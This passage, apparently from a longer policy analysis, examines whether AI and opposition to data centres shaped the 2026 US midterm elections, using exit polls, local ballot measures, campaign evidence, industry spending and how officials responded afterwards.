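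If the two polls are comparable, and everyone who ranked AI first would also have called data centres crucial, then only about one in 23 of the voters who called data centres crucial ranked AI first. With NBC's 3% instead, the share would be about one in eight.

Neither question measured how many votes AI changed. An issue changes a vote only if the voter sees a difference between the candidates on it and wouldn't have chosen the same candidate without it. Many of the 23% may have been Democrats who disliked data centres and would have voted for a Democrat anyway. But even 1% could matter in a close race, because if those voters had all switched from one party to the other, the margin would have moved by two points.

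Buchanan's poll also found that voters might welcome action on AI even though it hadn't driven their votes. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Because the question assumed there would be a crackdown, the answers are better evidence of which industries are unpopular than of how much regulation people want.

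Voters may also come to care more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% of likely voters expected it to become a more important political issue. People aren't necessarily good at predicting what they will care about, and the institute has an interest in the result.

### The local measures on data centres

Some voters could act on their views about data centres directly. There were 41 local ballot contests on data centre development, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted development or expressed opposition to it, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments. (Reason's count, published the day after the election, had the opponents losing two.)

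Support doesn't seem to have depended on party. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that voted for restrictions.

The 40 victories out of 41 measures are weaker evidence of national opinion than the count suggests. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Gardner cautions that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that their terms varied from bans to zoning rules. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) includes among the 40 victories a ban on a type of battery storage in Kansas, a 180-day pause on data centres in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio. The total therefore counts as opponents both voters who wanted six months to study a proposal and voters who wanted no data centres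 at all.

The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country either. A measure usually gets onto a local ballot because someone has proposed a data centre nearby and residents have organised against it. Places that would welcome one have less reason to hold a vote. National polls avoid this problem and still find large majorities against local data centres, including 76% in the exit poll. Most voters nationally therefore probably do oppose them, but by a smaller margin than the ballot results suggest.

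### Why a data centre is a poor stand-in for a model

Some campaigners treat the vote against data centres as a vote against AI. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as rising energy prices and distrust of big technology companies. The exit poll gives this view some support. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who see AI doing more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who think AI will help society were more open to one.

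In total, 76% of voters opposed a local data centre and 57% said that AI will mostly hurt society. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 19% of voters, or a quarter of the opponents, opposed a data centre without saying that AI will mostly hurt society.

In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo by the researchers who ran it, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, they gave mostly local reasons.

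| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Harm to quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

The article doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all respondents or only of opponents. Even if they are shares of all respondents, no more than one in five opponents (13/65) gave distrust of AI as a reason. Other opponents may also distrust AI but have left it out because they were asked about a building.

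The AI Policy Institute's June survey tested the connection more directly by varying the alternative to a local ban on data centres. In one question, the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules. In another, it was to allow them but subject the AI systems in them to "guardrails" covering safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining.

| Choice offered | Ban or stricter option | Alternative | Not sure |
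|---|---|---|---|
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails, or with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 21% |

Support for the data centre ban fell by 19 points, or a third, when the alternative included AI guardrails. The guardrails would not make data centres quieter or reduce their water use, so many people who opposed data centres must have been objecting partly to unregulated AI. Job protections may explain some of the change, because the AI Policy Institute put them in the same package as the safety rules.

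Even with AI guardrails, 38% of voters still wanted a ban on data centres. In the same survey, only 21% chose a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's over mandatory standards. At least 17% of voters therefore wanted to ban data centres but did not choose to ban more powerful AI. Many of them presumably object to the data centres themselves.

Local ballots don't offer the choice that split these two groups. A town can refuse a building or change its zoning, but it has little say over how a company tests the models it runs there. Someone who would accept a data centre if Congress regulated AI may still vote against it in the meantime. A "no" vote can therefore reflect a desire for national safety rules or just for less noise.

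People can support building data centres and still want dangerous models blocked. The Trump administration promoted data centres throughout 2026, and in June it issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5.

### Candidates and industry money

Data centres were also the AI issue that candidates fought over most visibly. CBS News names Sherrod Brown, who won the Senate race in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, among the Democrats who made data centres central to their campaigns.

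In Ohio, environmental campaigners attacked the Republican, Jon Husted, for supporting tax breaks for data centre developers. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that the issue was an "anchor" around his neck. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the centre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only". Abbott and the Republican candidate for the Senate, Ken Paxton, who had also changed his position, both lost.

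None of these was a contest over whether the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) summarises a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts, which found that their complaints about data centres were about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, comments by both parties' candidates went from mostly positive to mostly negative, and Republicans were more negative than Democrats.

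It is also doubtful how much the issue helped the winners. Supporters of the idea that it did have three main pieces of evidence:

- In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition still went with voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.
- A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the result, campaigns on the issue.
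- Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), from a progressive polling group, surveyed 3,000 midterm voters and found that the progressive position on AI led the conservative one by double digits.

All three show that voters preferred the Democrats' side, but not that this preference changed votes. The link in the August survey could also exist because people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat then adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

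By contrast, Reason reports an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine, which favours building data centres, still says the issue mattered, and suggests that Republicans had weakened its effect by turning against data centres themselves. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more likely to raise the subject. Either way, the comparison can't show that the ads lost votes.

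Frustration with the economy under President Trump was a much larger cause than AI, and could explain the Democrats' success on its own. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, driven by that frustration. Boak and colleagues reported that about two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and that about eight in ten of those voters chose Democrats.

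The same problem affects the results of the AI industry's spending. Leading the Future, a political network, said at its start in August 2025 that it had roughly $100 million behind it. Its funders include Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, and investors from Silicon Valley. Its affiliated groups supported candidates in both parties. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that such groups struggled to turn their money into victories, and Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters rejected industry-backed candidates.

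A large budget didn't protect the industry's preferred candidates, but it's harder to say whether voters were punishing them for the money. Any Republican the industry supported was running in a very bad year for Republicans, and voters may not have known who paid for an advertisement. A fairer test would compare industry-backed candidates with similar candidates who got no industry money. An even better test would be a race between two candidates who disagreed about restricting models but agreed on most other things.

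Most voters had no such choice. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that few Americans in the late-September AP-NORC poll thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI. People who trust neither party more than the other on an issue have little reason to switch parties over it, however strongly they feel.

### How officials responded

Politicians changed course quickly on data centres. Like Abbott and Paxton, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, grew more sceptical of them as the election approached, and he won another term. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several Democratic campaigns, saw these shifts as a sign of growing public resistance, though he acknowledged at the webinar that he hadn't seen the governors' internal polling.

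Before the election, President Trump said that people who want to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre, and days afterwards he threatened to penalise American companies that build them overseas, according to Talking Points Memo. He also resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. That figure probably includes people who object to other things about him, since he was unpopular on most subjects.

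The day after that poll ended, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. It is closer to voluntary review than to the required review that a majority of likely voters preferred in June. The accord doesn't seem to have reassured many people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in October, most voters said Trump and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously.

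State legislators have also not enacted the restrictions that the public supports in polls. New York legislators, for example, dropped the RAISE Act's ban on deploying unreasonably risky models.

By early December Congress had passed none of the bills that would let the government block or suspend a model. One of them, a Senate draft, would also override state AI laws, which could make it unpopular. Only 16% of likely voters, and no more than 20% in either party, told the AI Policy Institute that they would bar states from regulating AI. But 50% said states should regulate until Congress passes a federal law, and those voters might accept the draft if they thought the federal rules were strong enough to replace the state ones. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely and would have more reason to object.

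Low salience is a plausible reason for the difference between data centres and models. A governor who allows an unpopular data centre angers residents of a particular place, who know whom to blame. A senator who lets a bill on dangerous models stall disappoints many more people, but hardly any of them will base their vote on it. Legislators had other reasons to hesitate, including the industry's money, the president's opposition to slowing AI and disagreement about who should judge a model.

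The researchers in Talking Points Memo argue that the election gave Democrats an incentive to put AI regulation on the agenda of the new Congress. But it gave them a clearer incentive to act on data centres. Democrats could reward the voters who called the issue crucial by protecting households from higher electricity bills, without changing the rules for frontier models. Mamo doubted that even the local votes amounted to a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

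Officials have restricted models without public pressure, as the Commerce Department did in June on grounds of national security. Voters' inattention may even have made that easier. It also means that an administration that decides to leave a dangerous model on the market can expect to lose few votes over it unless the model does visible harm.
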